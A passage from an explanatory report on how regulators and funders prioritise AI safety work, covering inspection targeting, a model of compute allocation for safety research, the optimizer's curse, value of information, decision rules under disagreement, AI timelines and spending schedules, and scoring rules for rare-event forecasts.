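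The score measures the size of a risk, so a regulator that simply works down the list assigns inspectors the way a funder assigns money when it funds the largest risk first.

### The riskiest firm may be the wrong one to inspect

Suppose a regulator oversees companies that develop AI models and companies that build apps with them (all figures are invented).

| | Model developer | App maker |
|---|---|---|
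| Harm if the firm breaks the rules | 5 units | 2 units |
| Probability of a breach without an inspection | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of a breach after an inspection | 27% | 10% |
| Expected harm without an inspection | 1.5 units | 0.6 units |
| Harm that an inspection prevents | 0.15 units | 0.40 units |

The developer is 2.5 times as risky as the app maker, but inspecting the app maker prevents 2.7 times as much harm. Perhaps app makers mostly commit simple breaches that an inspector can spot and explain, while few inspectors understand a developer's training methods well enough to find what is wrong.

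If there are 100 firms of each kind and the regulator can make 100 visits, inspecting only developers prevents 15 units of harm. Dividing the visits in proportion to risk prevents about 22, and inspecting only app makers prevents 40. Visits to developers would be as worthwhile as visits to app makers if each cut the probability of a breach by 8 percentage points instead of 3. The regulator might therefore do better to hire inspectors with more technical skill than to give up on developers.

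Black and Baldwin make the same point with two imaginary firms. Spending £5,000 on enforcement lowers the risk from a well-organised firm with one site from 80 units to 20, but lowers the risk from a disorganised firm with many sites only from 90 to 70. They suggest that regulators also carry out an "amenability analysis", which estimates how a firm would respond to different kinds of intervention and how much risk each pound would remove.

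They advise keeping this analysis separate from the risk score. Raising the scores of uncooperative firms would make inspectors spend most of their time where they achieve least, while lowering them would teach firms that resistance keeps inspectors away. With two figures, the regulator can decide openly how to divide effort between the largest risks and those that are easiest to reduce.

Separate figures also help a regulator decide what to do during a visit. Two firms may have the same high score, one because its managers do not understand the rules and the other because its managers do not care about them. Advice may be enough for the first firm, but the second may need a penalty.

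The hard part is estimating the reductions. Black and Baldwin think regulators can do this for common accidents at firms they know well, but that it is extremely hard for rare events. For the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models, figures like the 27% in the table would therefore have to come from expert judgment.

### Inspection as a deterrent

The 40-unit benefit in the example is an overestimate if developers behave worse once they know nobody will visit them. Suppose each one's probability of a breach rises from 30% to 36%. Across 100 developers, this adds 30 units of expected harm, which cancels three-quarters of the benefit. A rise of more than 8 points would outweigh the benefit.

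A better plan would be to send 90 inspectors to app makers and 10 to developers chosen at random. The visits themselves would prevent 37.5 units, 2.5 fewer than before, but any developer might be visited. The plan is worthwhile if the threat of a visit lowers developers' probability of a breach by just half a percentage point.

How well inspections deter violations also depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a safety test and has a 10% chance of being inspected. If an inspection would certainly reveal the skipped test, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make skipping it unprofitable. If inspectors would notice only half the time, the fine has to exceed $20 million.

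Hampton recommended that regulators always carry out a few random inspections, mainly to check whether their risk assessments were right. Black and Baldwin agree that these visits may also deter firms from breaking the rules. They add that random visits reveal new risks only if inspectors look beyond the usual list.

Heavy penalties can, however, make firms less willing to share information. One Australian financial regulator supervises risky institutions closely but avoids formal enforcement, while another relies much more on deterrence. An Australian lawyer joked that firms answer the first regulator's questions but call their lawyers when the second one asks. This is only an anecdote, but the problem would be serious for an AI regulator, which would depend on companies for information about unreleased models. A regulator could reduce the problem by fining companies less for faults they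 report themselves.

### Checking the regulator's own work

Interactions like this one, between penalties and information, are part of a wider critique of risk scoring. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) argued that regulators should respond to how a firm works and thinks as well as to its attitude. They should also respond to the institutions around the regulator, how the regulator's tools affect one another, the regulator's own performance, and change. Their 2010 article applies this argument to risk-based regulation.

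A regulator's performance is hard to measure because a disaster that does not happen leaves no evidence of what prevented it. If a town has no salmonella outbreak for a year, the reason may be good inspections, stricter supermarkets or luck. Performance is easier to measure where accidents are common. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, can compare changes in the number of slips and trips with changes in its own policies, although other causes may also affect the number.

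For rarer events, some regulators check a year later whether their assessments of individual firms were right. Black and Baldwin report that such checks showed supervisors overestimating the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. One regulator then changed the weight it gave to those assessments. An AI regulator could likewise compare its ratings of companies' safeguards with later attacks and near misses. A fall in average risk scores is much weaker evidence, because officials can manipulate the scores and the scoring system may omit some risks.

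Evidence from firms can also be misleading. When Britain's financial regulator required firms to show that they treated customers fairly, some submitted customer satisfaction surveys. The regulator objected that customers might be happy with an unsuitable investment because they could not judge the advice they received. Users' satisfaction with an AI model would be similarly poor evidence that the model is safe.

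The critique's last element, change, matters because officials can become attached to a scoring system that reflects old risks. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, banks packaged loans and sold them on, which helped to concentrate risk and link banks' weaknesses. Regulators believed that this made banks safer by spreading the risk, and they could not have discovered the problem by scoring banks one at a time. An AI regulator that scored companies separately could also miss a shared weakness, such as a flawed safety test that they all use.

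Canada's banking regulator responded to the crisis by creating a committee of supervisors and senior managers to identify emerging risks. The committee uses some staff time that would otherwise go to known risks, but it gives inspectors somewhere to report a problem that does not fit the scoring system.

### How official AI bodies set priorities

In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three factors in choosing what to study:

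- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse;
- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to provide the solution.

The agenda, which the trade association techUK (2025) described in May 2025 as recently published, covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can also help people cause harm), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, AI's effects on society and the economy, and AI used to manipulate people. The institute says the list may change, and it was also considering work against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

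The agenda does not weight the factors, rank the six areas, or estimate how much risk another researcher would remove in each. The first two factors concern the size of a risk and AI's contribution to it. The third comes closest to marginal return, because work that only a government can do is less likely to happen without the AI Security Institute, but it does not measure how much that work would reduce the risk. The institute withholds some of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive, so it may make such estimates privately.

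Some of the institute's research could supply the missing figures. It tries to measure how much AI helps criminals beyond what they could already find on the internet. It also plans to ask experts which computer systems are most vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks, so that it can prioritise the most promising defences. For autonomous systems, it uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that lead to an accident. From these diagrams, analysts can calculate the importance measures that nuclear regulators use.

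The amount of detail a research agenda gives a subject is a poor guide to its priority. The AI Security Institute warns that the length of an entry in its Alignment Project agenda does not indicate the subject's importance, because much of the difference in length reflects what the institute and its collaborators have worked on so far.

The institute is a research body, so it influences companies mainly by testing their models and sharing what it finds. In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 relies on commitments by companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes how six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. They also agreed to have internal teams check that the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a committee of each company's board oversee the results.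 The accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research or what companies should give up to provide it.

### Who should give up computing power for safety

The economist Li Gan studies that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a preprint dated November 2026. In his model, a regulator wants an AI company to do more safety research. The computing power for this can come from the company's customers, who then get less service, or from its research into more capable AI. The model's numbers are assumptions for one scenario, not forecasts.

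The scenario covers 18 months, during which AI advances from automating programmers' work to outperforming the best human experts. The company initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it keeps these shares, the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%.

At any moment, the danger is

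hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk per month of having a model as capable as the current one, *k* is the risk from each further gain in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves all later hazard. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Taking computing power from capability research slows progress, while taking it from customers does not. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the risk *h* at each level. Customers lose something in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available when the capability research is finished.

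The regulator limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. The regulator also allows no capability advance to be delayed by more than 12 months, in case a rival overtakes the company.

To compare the two sources, Gan starts from a plan that already gives safety 14.8% of computing power, with all the extra taken from customers. He then calculates how much hazard a further small transfer would remove per unit of service customers lose.

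| Source of the extra computing power | Hazard removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the computing power it frees | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.111 |

This is a comparison of marginal returns, measured in lost service instead of dollars. Drawing on customers loses less service than drawing on capability research if customers can use more than 63.5% of computing power after the 18 months, and loses more if they can use less than that. In the table's second row, customers would eventually get 95%, so delaying that moment would lose them a lot of service. In the third row, they would stay at 45%, so a delay would lose them much less.

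The timing of safety research also makes a large difference:

| Plan within the 11.5% limit | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 75% |
| Customers pay, and safety gets 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Customers pay, and safety gets more than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Early safety research protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from it, because computing power is scarcer and models are less useful at the start. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves on the 51% by less than one percentage point.

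The fall from 75% to 51% cuts *H* roughly in half, from 1.39 to 0.71. The same approach lowers an initial probability of 25% to 14%, which also halves *H*.

The choice of which activity should give up computing power for safety work is less stable. If the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of their service, capability research becomes the better source even when customers could use all the computing power it frees. This also happens at the 11.5% limit if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power. According to the preprint, accounts from the AI company Anthropic imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. Gan concludes that a company like this should free computing power for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal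 use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

The estimated benefits of safety research come largely from Gan's assumptions. The 75% probability of catastrophe is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut this to 40%. Under these assumptions, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% lowers the probability from 75% to 58%, which implies a responsiveness of about 0.24. That is well above the 0.03 to 0.10 in the earlier four-domain example, but it is not independent evidence that safety research is that effective.

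The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches the final level. In one variant where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe is 99.25% under a plan with constant shares and the same 11.5% limit. A regulator who doubts this assumption should put little weight on the 51%, although the 63.5% threshold for deciding who pays changes by less than three percentage points.

In practice, the regulator would also have to tell safety research from capability research. In the model, the regulator can observe each use and enforce the shares, but a real company could relabel ordinary research as safety work, and some real safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on staff's best efforts to label one week's work. An auditor would need much better records to check whether a company had raised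 its safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

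## Allocating when estimates and timelines are uncertain

If a funder ranks domains by estimated marginal return, the top domain will usually return less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Overestimating a domain's return moves it up the ranking, so the top domain's return has probably been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a correction.

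### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three projects are equally good and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent error. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With 30 equally good projects, the average excess is about 2 standard deviations.

The effect is smaller when the projects' true values differ. The next table covers three projects with evenly spaced true values, with both the gap between them and the overestimate measured in standard deviations of the error. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

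| Gap between neighbouring projects | Average overestimate of the chosen project | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, distinguishes expecting too much from the top-ranked project from choosing the wrong project. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the funder should expect less from it than the estimate suggests. This matters if the alternative is to save the money.

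Picking the option with the highest estimate works less well when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 15 well-evidenced charity programmes and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors for the speculative programmes were four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative programme 93% of the time, and choosing by estimate between the best-looking programme of each kind picked the worse one about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

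AI safety funders face the same kind of comparison. A company can count how often a safeguard fails, while the chance that a publicity campaign changes a vote is mostly a guess. Outreach can therefore rank first just because its estimates are less reliable.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's correction moves each estimate towards a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before studying that particular option. The corrected value is

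*α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior, where *α* = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ variance of true values)

If the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, *α* is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If the errors are large, most of the weight goes to the prior.

Estimates of marginal return can differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose the log errors have four times the variance of the true log differences. Then *α* is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, so an estimate ten times the median should count as 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times the median, and an estimate 100 times the median should count as about 2.5 times.

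In the four-domain example, outreach had the highest marginal return, at 0.0030 percentage points per $1 million, and biological misuse had 0.0020. Suppose the evidence is good for biological misuse and cyberattack (*α* = 0.8) but poor for outreach and loss of control (*α* = 0.2). With the median of the four domains as the prior, outreach falls to 0.0016 and biological misuse only to 0.0019, so biological misuse now ranks above outreach. The funder would then give $46 million of its $60 million to biological misuse, $8 million to outreach, and $6 million to loss of control, which previously received nothing.

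Four invented figures are a poor basis for a prior, and real funders have trouble finding a better one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prior from data on experiments at Meta and reports less bias than existing methods. Nobody has comparable measurements of reductions in catastrophic risk. titotal lists further obstacles, including errors that several estimates share. Shared errors weaken the winner's curse, so a funder who treats them as independent will correct too much. Extra scrutiny of the leading options also removes some of the error, so applying the full correction afterward would correct for that part twice.

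GiveWell has faced this criticism for years. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* summarises Noah Haber's argument that the programmes above GiveWell's funding threshold will tend to be those with lucky estimates. According to titotal, GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse, but it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment.

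When the evidence is clearly weaker for some domains than for others, a rough correction is better than none. Taking every estimate at face value means setting *α* to 1 for every domain, which would be hard to defend for a publicity campaign.

### What better information is worth

A funder can also improve a noisy estimate before spending the money. Suppose the funder in the four-domain example is unsure of the 0.03 estimate for the responsiveness of outreach. The true value is equally likely to be 0.054 or 0.006, and a study could reveal which.

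| What the funder knows | To biological misuse | To outreach | Expected risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average, 0.03 | $31 million | $29 million | 0.115 |
| Responsiveness is 0.054 | $5 million | $55 million | 0.178 |
| Responsiveness is 0.006 | $60 million | 0 | 0.094 |

A funder who learns the study's answer before dividing the money can expect to remove 0.136 points, the average of the last two rows, which is 0.021 more than without the study. An uninformed funder would need $74.5 million to remove as much, so learning the answer is worth about as much as adding $14.5 million to the $60 million budget. If the funder had to pay for the study from the same $60 million, it could spend up to about $13 million on it without ending up worse off.

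The answer is valuable because it would change where most of the money goes. If the two possible values were 0.025 and 0.035, the division would barely change, and knowing the answer would be worth only about $0.6 million. The answers to many interesting questions about AI risk would also barely change the division. A more precise estimate of the risk from cyberattack would be worth nothing to this funder unless it could raise the estimated marginal return there almost fourfold.

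Real studies can also be wrong. If this one had an 80% chance of identifying the responsiveness correctly, it would be worth about $5 million, roughly a third of the value of an answer that was certain to be right.

### Trial grants

A small trial grant is often the cheapest way to find out whether a project works. The funder might pay $2 million for a campaign in one state, see whether legislators change their votes, and then decide whether to fund the rest. If the trial gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth more than twice its cost, even if the campaign achieved nothing. Some funders are set up to make grants of this size. Manifund says its platform can make grants within days, and it lists a training organisation that began giving fast grants to new projects and individuals in 2026.

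However, a failed trial may mean either that the approach is wrong or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can keep working on existing approaches or spend resources to think of a new one. If they know how hard the problem is, they should never return to an approach they have abandoned. If they don't, they should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, each time putting more effort into the existing approaches before looking for another.

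A funder should keep a record of failed trials and reconsider them when the alternatives also fail. In an invented example, a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that an approach is sound and, independently, a 50% chance that the problem is hard. A trial of a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard, and an unsound approach always fails. After one failure, the chance that the approach is sound drops to 33%. If other approaches also fail and the funder concludes that the problem is hard, that chance rises to 44%, because even a sound approach would probably have failed its first trial.

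A funder learns least from small trials when the work achieves little below a minimum size. If a political campaign needs $40 million to reach most voters, the failure of a $2 million version is weak evidence against the full campaign.

### Learning too late

Information is worthless once it can no longer affect the spending, so the answer would be worth nothing if it arrived after the funder had spent the whole $60 million. If the funder had spent half the money according to the original plan, the answer would still be worth about two-thirds as much as it would have been before any spending.

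In the example, waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if the delay reduces what the money would achieve by less than 16%. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumes, the answer would have to arrive within about nine months. The funder can reduce the loss from waiting by giving $5 million to biological misuse immediately, since that area would receive at least that much whatever the answer was.

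Political work can have tighter deadlines. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, justified a grant for polling and communications in the UK by citing the "narrow window" in which the country's AI safety institutions are politically vulnerable. It argued that defending them now would cost far less than rebuilding them later. A two-year study of whether such campaigns work would finish after that window had closed.

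### Rules for disagreement that remains

Some disagreements will remain after any study a funder can afford. Suppose half of a foundation's board thinks AI is dangerous mainly because nobody knows how to make it safe, and the other half thinks the main problem is that companies lack an incentive to use what is already known. The foundation gives the know-how view a 60% chance of being right and the incentives view 40%. It has $60 million to spend. Assume that returns do not diminish, so half the money achieves half as much, and that payoffs are measured in invented units of risk removed.

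| All $60 million goes to | If know-how is the obstacle | If incentives are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 10 | 0 |
| Independent testing of AI models | 5 | 12 |
| Outreach | 0 | 20 |

Four rules give four different divisions:

| Rule | Research | Testing | Outreach | Payoff if know-how | Payoff if incentives | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 0 | 0 | $60 million | 0 | 20 | 8.0 |
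| Minimax regret | 0 | $46 million | $14 million | 3.8 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| Divide the budget among worldviews | $36 million | 0 | $24 million | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Bargain among worldviews | $16 million | $44 million | 0 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 |

*Maximising expected value* means multiplying each option's possible payoffs by their probabilities, adding the results, and choosing the option with the largest total. If the probabilities and payoffs are right, no other rule will do better on average over many decisions. But a small error in them can change the whole allocation. If the figure for outreach were 19 instead of 20, all $60 million would move to testing. An extreme claim, such as a tiny probability of vast harm, can also dominate the budget.

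*Minimax regret* picks the division whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a division's payoff falls short of the best possible payoff under a given view. Here the funder's regret would be about 6.2 units under either view. People can use the rule without agreeing on probabilities, but this also means it would give the same division if the chance that incentives were the obstacle were only 5%, when almost anyone would prefer research. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Robert Wiblin, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes in planning for advanced AI. He is referring to the feeling of having wasted years on a project, but the criticism applies to the formal rule too.

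*Dividing the budget among worldviews* gives each view a share, here in proportion to its probability, to be spent on the option that is best according to that view. A commenter from Coefficient Giving wrote under titotal's post that the optimizer's curse is one of many reasons to find this approach attractive. Wild estimates under one view can't move money out of another view's share, and nobody has to convert the two views' payoffs into a common unit. The drawback, as the table shows, is that the bargain removes more risk whichever view is right, so the two halves of the board would be foolish to spend their shares separately.

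*Bargaining* starts from those separate shares and looks for a deal that both sides prefer. The version in the table, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, maximises one side's gain multiplied by the other's. Both sides rate testing reasonably well, so this rule finds the compromise that the previous one misses. But the result depends on what happens without a deal. If the board would then spend nothing, the formula puts the entire $60 million into testing. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate how much it likes its favourite.

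For a single funder with tolerable estimates, expected value is the best default, provided the funder shrinks the estimates first. In the example, the first two rules differ by only 0.2 units in expected payoff, so a cautious funder could follow minimax regret and give up little. Bargaining suits a board whose members hold opposing views and will have to work together again. Dividing the budget is easier than negotiating, but the members should at least check for projects they all rate second.

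Some people defend dividing the budget by pointing out that forecasters do well when they combine several models. A commenter on titotal's post objected that this supports combining predictions but doesn't show that people should combine decisions. Someone who averages several forecasts and then maximises expected value may still put everything into one project.

### Two reasons to spread money

A funder who supports many projects may be responding to diminishing returns or to doubt, and the two call for different behaviour later. In the four-domain example, the funder had no doubt about the figures and still divided $60 million almost equally between biological misuse and outreach. Under the expected-value rule, doubt alone is no reason to spread money, because the expected fall in risk depends only on the average responsiveness. Adding doubt about outreach therefore did not change the division.

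Uncertainty is a reason to spread funding across projects when the funder can learn from the results, or when it needs only one project to succeed and wants projects that are unlikely to fail together. A board can also have reason to spread funding if it wants to respect several views. The UK AI Security Institute announced 60 recipients in the first round of its £27 million Alignment Project. The institute should keep funding many research groups if the best ones can each use only a limited sum. But if it funded 60 because nobody yet knows which approaches work, it should concentrate the money as soon as the results show which do.

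Funders should therefore write down their reason for the grants when they make them. Otherwise, trials can turn into 60 permanent commitments that nobody would have chosen knowing the results.

### Work for early and late AI

The arrival date of advanced AI is the hardest uncertainty to reduce by study. Work that produces results soon, such as better monitoring of today's models, is useful if advanced AI arrives early but may be out of date if it arrives late. Slow work, such as founding a research field, takes years to produce results and is useless if advanced AI arrives first. The invented figures below give the value per dollar of each, where "early" means before the slow work produces results.

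| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 1 | 0.4 |
| Slow work | 0 | 1.2 |

If *p* is the chance of early arrival, fast work is worth *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) and slow work is worth 1.2(1 − *p*). They are equal when *p* is 44%.

Forecasts in 2026 fall on both sides of that figure. Ord's *Broad Timelines* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance of it by 2028, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and to double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of such AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has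 a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

The next table applies these forecasts to the invented values. If returns to both kinds of work are logarithmic, everyone's combined effort should be divided in proportion to the two values, as in the last column.

| Chance of early arrival | Value of fast work | Value of slow work | Fast work's share of total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, within five years) | 0.52 | 0.96 | 35% |
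| 44% (break-even) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 50% (Kokotajlo, by 2030) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 54% |
| 63% (Kokotajlo, by January 2033) | 0.78 | 0.44 | 64% |

If returns did not diminish, Ord would put everything into slow work and Kokotajlo would put everything into fast work for any project that produces results after 2030. With diminishing returns, each would put more than a third of the total into the kind of work the other prefers. Even Kokotajlo should prefer slow work for a project that produces results by 2028, because he gives only a 27% chance that AI will arrive before then.

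Individual funders should consider what others are already doing. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early, while people who already work on AI safety may give it too much weight. If he is right, an AI safety funder's next dollar does more good in slow work than the table suggests. He estimates that a project taking five years might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could come first, which is a modest loss if the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative. He also argues that individuals need not hedge, so somebody with a rare chance to build an institution should take it, as long as others prepare for AI arriving early.

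There are older arguments on the other side. Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a project in which Cotton-Barratt noted that work on distant problems can still be done later, when more people will be available, while work on near problems has to happen now or never. People are also worse at seeing what distant problems will require. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord adds that some work, including choosing a field's direction and helping it grow, is worth most when done early. Training researchers is therefore a better choice for slow work than trying to solve the detailed safety problems of systems that nobody has designed.

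### Spending now or saving

A funder can also keep money for later. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder who spends on safety research and on influence over AI developers, and earns interest on the rest. They recommended spending between 5% and 35% of capital a year, and estimated that the field was spending at most 3% at the time.

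| Difficulty of a good outcome | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The bottom row varies most because success in the model is an S-shaped function of preparation. If the problem is hard and time is short, the funder needs to spend quickly to have much chance. With decades to go, the funder can save now and reach the steep part of the curve later. Research and influence each received about half the money in every scenario, but this split depends on how well one can replace the other. If they were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money would go to research. The model is four years old, so someone whose median estimate is still 2030 has less time left than its 2030 column assumed.

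The model also allows for a warning period, when everyone knows that advanced AI is close. If funders could usefully spend 10% of their money in the last six months, its measure of success would rise by 36%. Surprisingly, expecting such a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) finds a large gain from correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and became convinced of short ones would gain 40% by changing the spending schedule, and one who moved the other way would gain 20%. Small changes in confidence made little difference. Ord says the uncertainty is unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, so a funder can't plan to wait for the answer.

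### What automated research changes

Automated research could strengthen the case for saving. If AI systems will soon do safety research cheaply, a dollar saved today may buy much more of it later. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose it would buy three times as much in two years, with a 60% chance of still being in time. Saving would then be worth 1.8 times as much as spending now. With a 30% chance, it would be worth only 0.9 times as much.

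These two quantities are linked, because the AI systems that make safety research cheaper also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Ord warns that this development may speed up more than safety work does. So a funder who expects research to become much cheaper should also expect to have less time to buy it.

Automation can move the 44% break-even chance of early AI in either direction. If it speeds up slow work enough to make it worth 0.3 when AI comes early, the break-even rises to 53%, which favours slow work. But if AI systems could later redo that work with little effort, making it worth only 0.6 to do by hand today when AI comes late, the break-even falls to 17%, and fast work would be the better choice even at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival.

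The best use of money now may be to prepare for automated research. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, urges funders to support work that could productively use more than $100 million of computing power or automated labour. People must be able to check the results of that work, since an AI system that produces thousands of plausible but wrong safety arguments would make matters worse. Researchers need to develop ways to do this before cheap automated labour becomes available.

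The money expected from other donors is another reason to spend sooner. According to The Counterfactual, the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity, and the co-founders of Anthropic have pledged 80% of their wealth. The post *We need unhobbled donors* argues that current funders should therefore focus on starting projects that larger donors can expand later. Equity can lose its value before anyone donates it, but by 2028 the field may no longer lack the money a small funder has saved to give.

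### When to revise the allocation

An allocation based on uncertain estimates needs conditions under which the funder will change it. It is better to set them in advance, while nobody has a failing project to defend. For the original $31 million and $29 million division, the conditions could be these:

| What the funder learns | Threshold | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness of outreach (assumed 0.03) | Below 0.0125 | Outreach gets nothing |
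| | Above 0.06 | Biological misuse gets nothing |
| Responsiveness of loss of control (assumed 0.04) | Above 0.061 | Loss of control starts to receive money |
| Others' spending on outreach (assumed $30 million) | Above $72 million | Outreach gets nothing |
| Chance that AI arrives before slow work pays off | Crosses 44% | Fast or slow work gets the larger share |

Each threshold holds only if the other figures stay the same. When an estimate changes but stays well within its threshold, reallocation can usually wait. If the responsiveness of outreach turned out to be 0.04, keeping the original division would lose only about 2% of the achievable risk reduction, which may be less than would be lost by ending grants and dismissing staff.

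Some events should trigger a review. A serious AI incident may make officials willing to pass a law they had ignored for years, and a failed vote may end a campaign's chances until the next election. A trial's results should also prompt a review, and the funder should set the date for it when making the grant.

Funders need to check others' spending on a schedule, because nothing dramatic happens when it passes a threshold. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is on course to more than triple in 2026. If others' spending on outreach grew that fast, it would pass $72 million within a year, and a funder who reviewed the allocation every two years could spend more than twelve months paying for work that no longer needed the money.

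## How the rankings perform when catastrophes are rare

The size of a risk is much harder to check than other funders' spending. The obvious way to check it is to count catastrophes, but decades may pass without one.

### What quiet years show

Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of catastrophe in a domain at 2%, another puts it at 1%, and a funder thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 98% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favor of the 2% figure by 0.98 ÷ 0.99. Ten quiet years reduce those odds by only about 10%, which lowers the funder's confidence in the 2% figure from 50% to 47%. Reducing the odds to 1 to 20 takes about 295 quiet years.

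A catastrophe would double the odds in favour of the 2% figure, and 68 quiet years would then undo that change. Responsiveness is even harder to learn this way. If a programme lowered a 2% annual risk to 1.8%, it would take nearly 1,500 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the programme had worked. These calculations also assume a constant risk, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

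Large earthquakes are also rare, but seismologists can test a forecast in many places at once. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how forecasters divide a region into squares of 0.1 by 0.1 degrees and estimate the number of earthquakes in each over five years. A region ten degrees on each side contains 10,000 such squares, whereas forecasters of a worldwide AI catastrophe would have only one outcome to check over the same period.

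### Scoring forecasts of rare events

When outcomes are scarce, a funder might rely on people who have forecast well before. To identify them, researchers use scoring rules, which turn a probability and an outcome into a score. A rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. Two rules are common:

- The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is −2(*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
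- The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while the other says 3% (invented figures). The 0.1% forecast gets the better Brier score on average, because it is only 0.9 percentage points from the truth and 3% is 2 points away. The 3% forecast gets the better logarithmic score on average, because ratios matter more on that score, and 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten while 3% is too high by a factor of three. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. On the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

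The choice of scoring rule should depend on which errors do the most damage. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a major hurricane. A 0.1% chance may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify significant preparations, and a 10% chance could justify compulsory evacuation. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the logarithmic score for rare events such as drought in the UK. The logarithmic score also seems better for AI catastrophes, since a forecaster who dismisses a real risk entirely does more harm than one who overstates it threefold.

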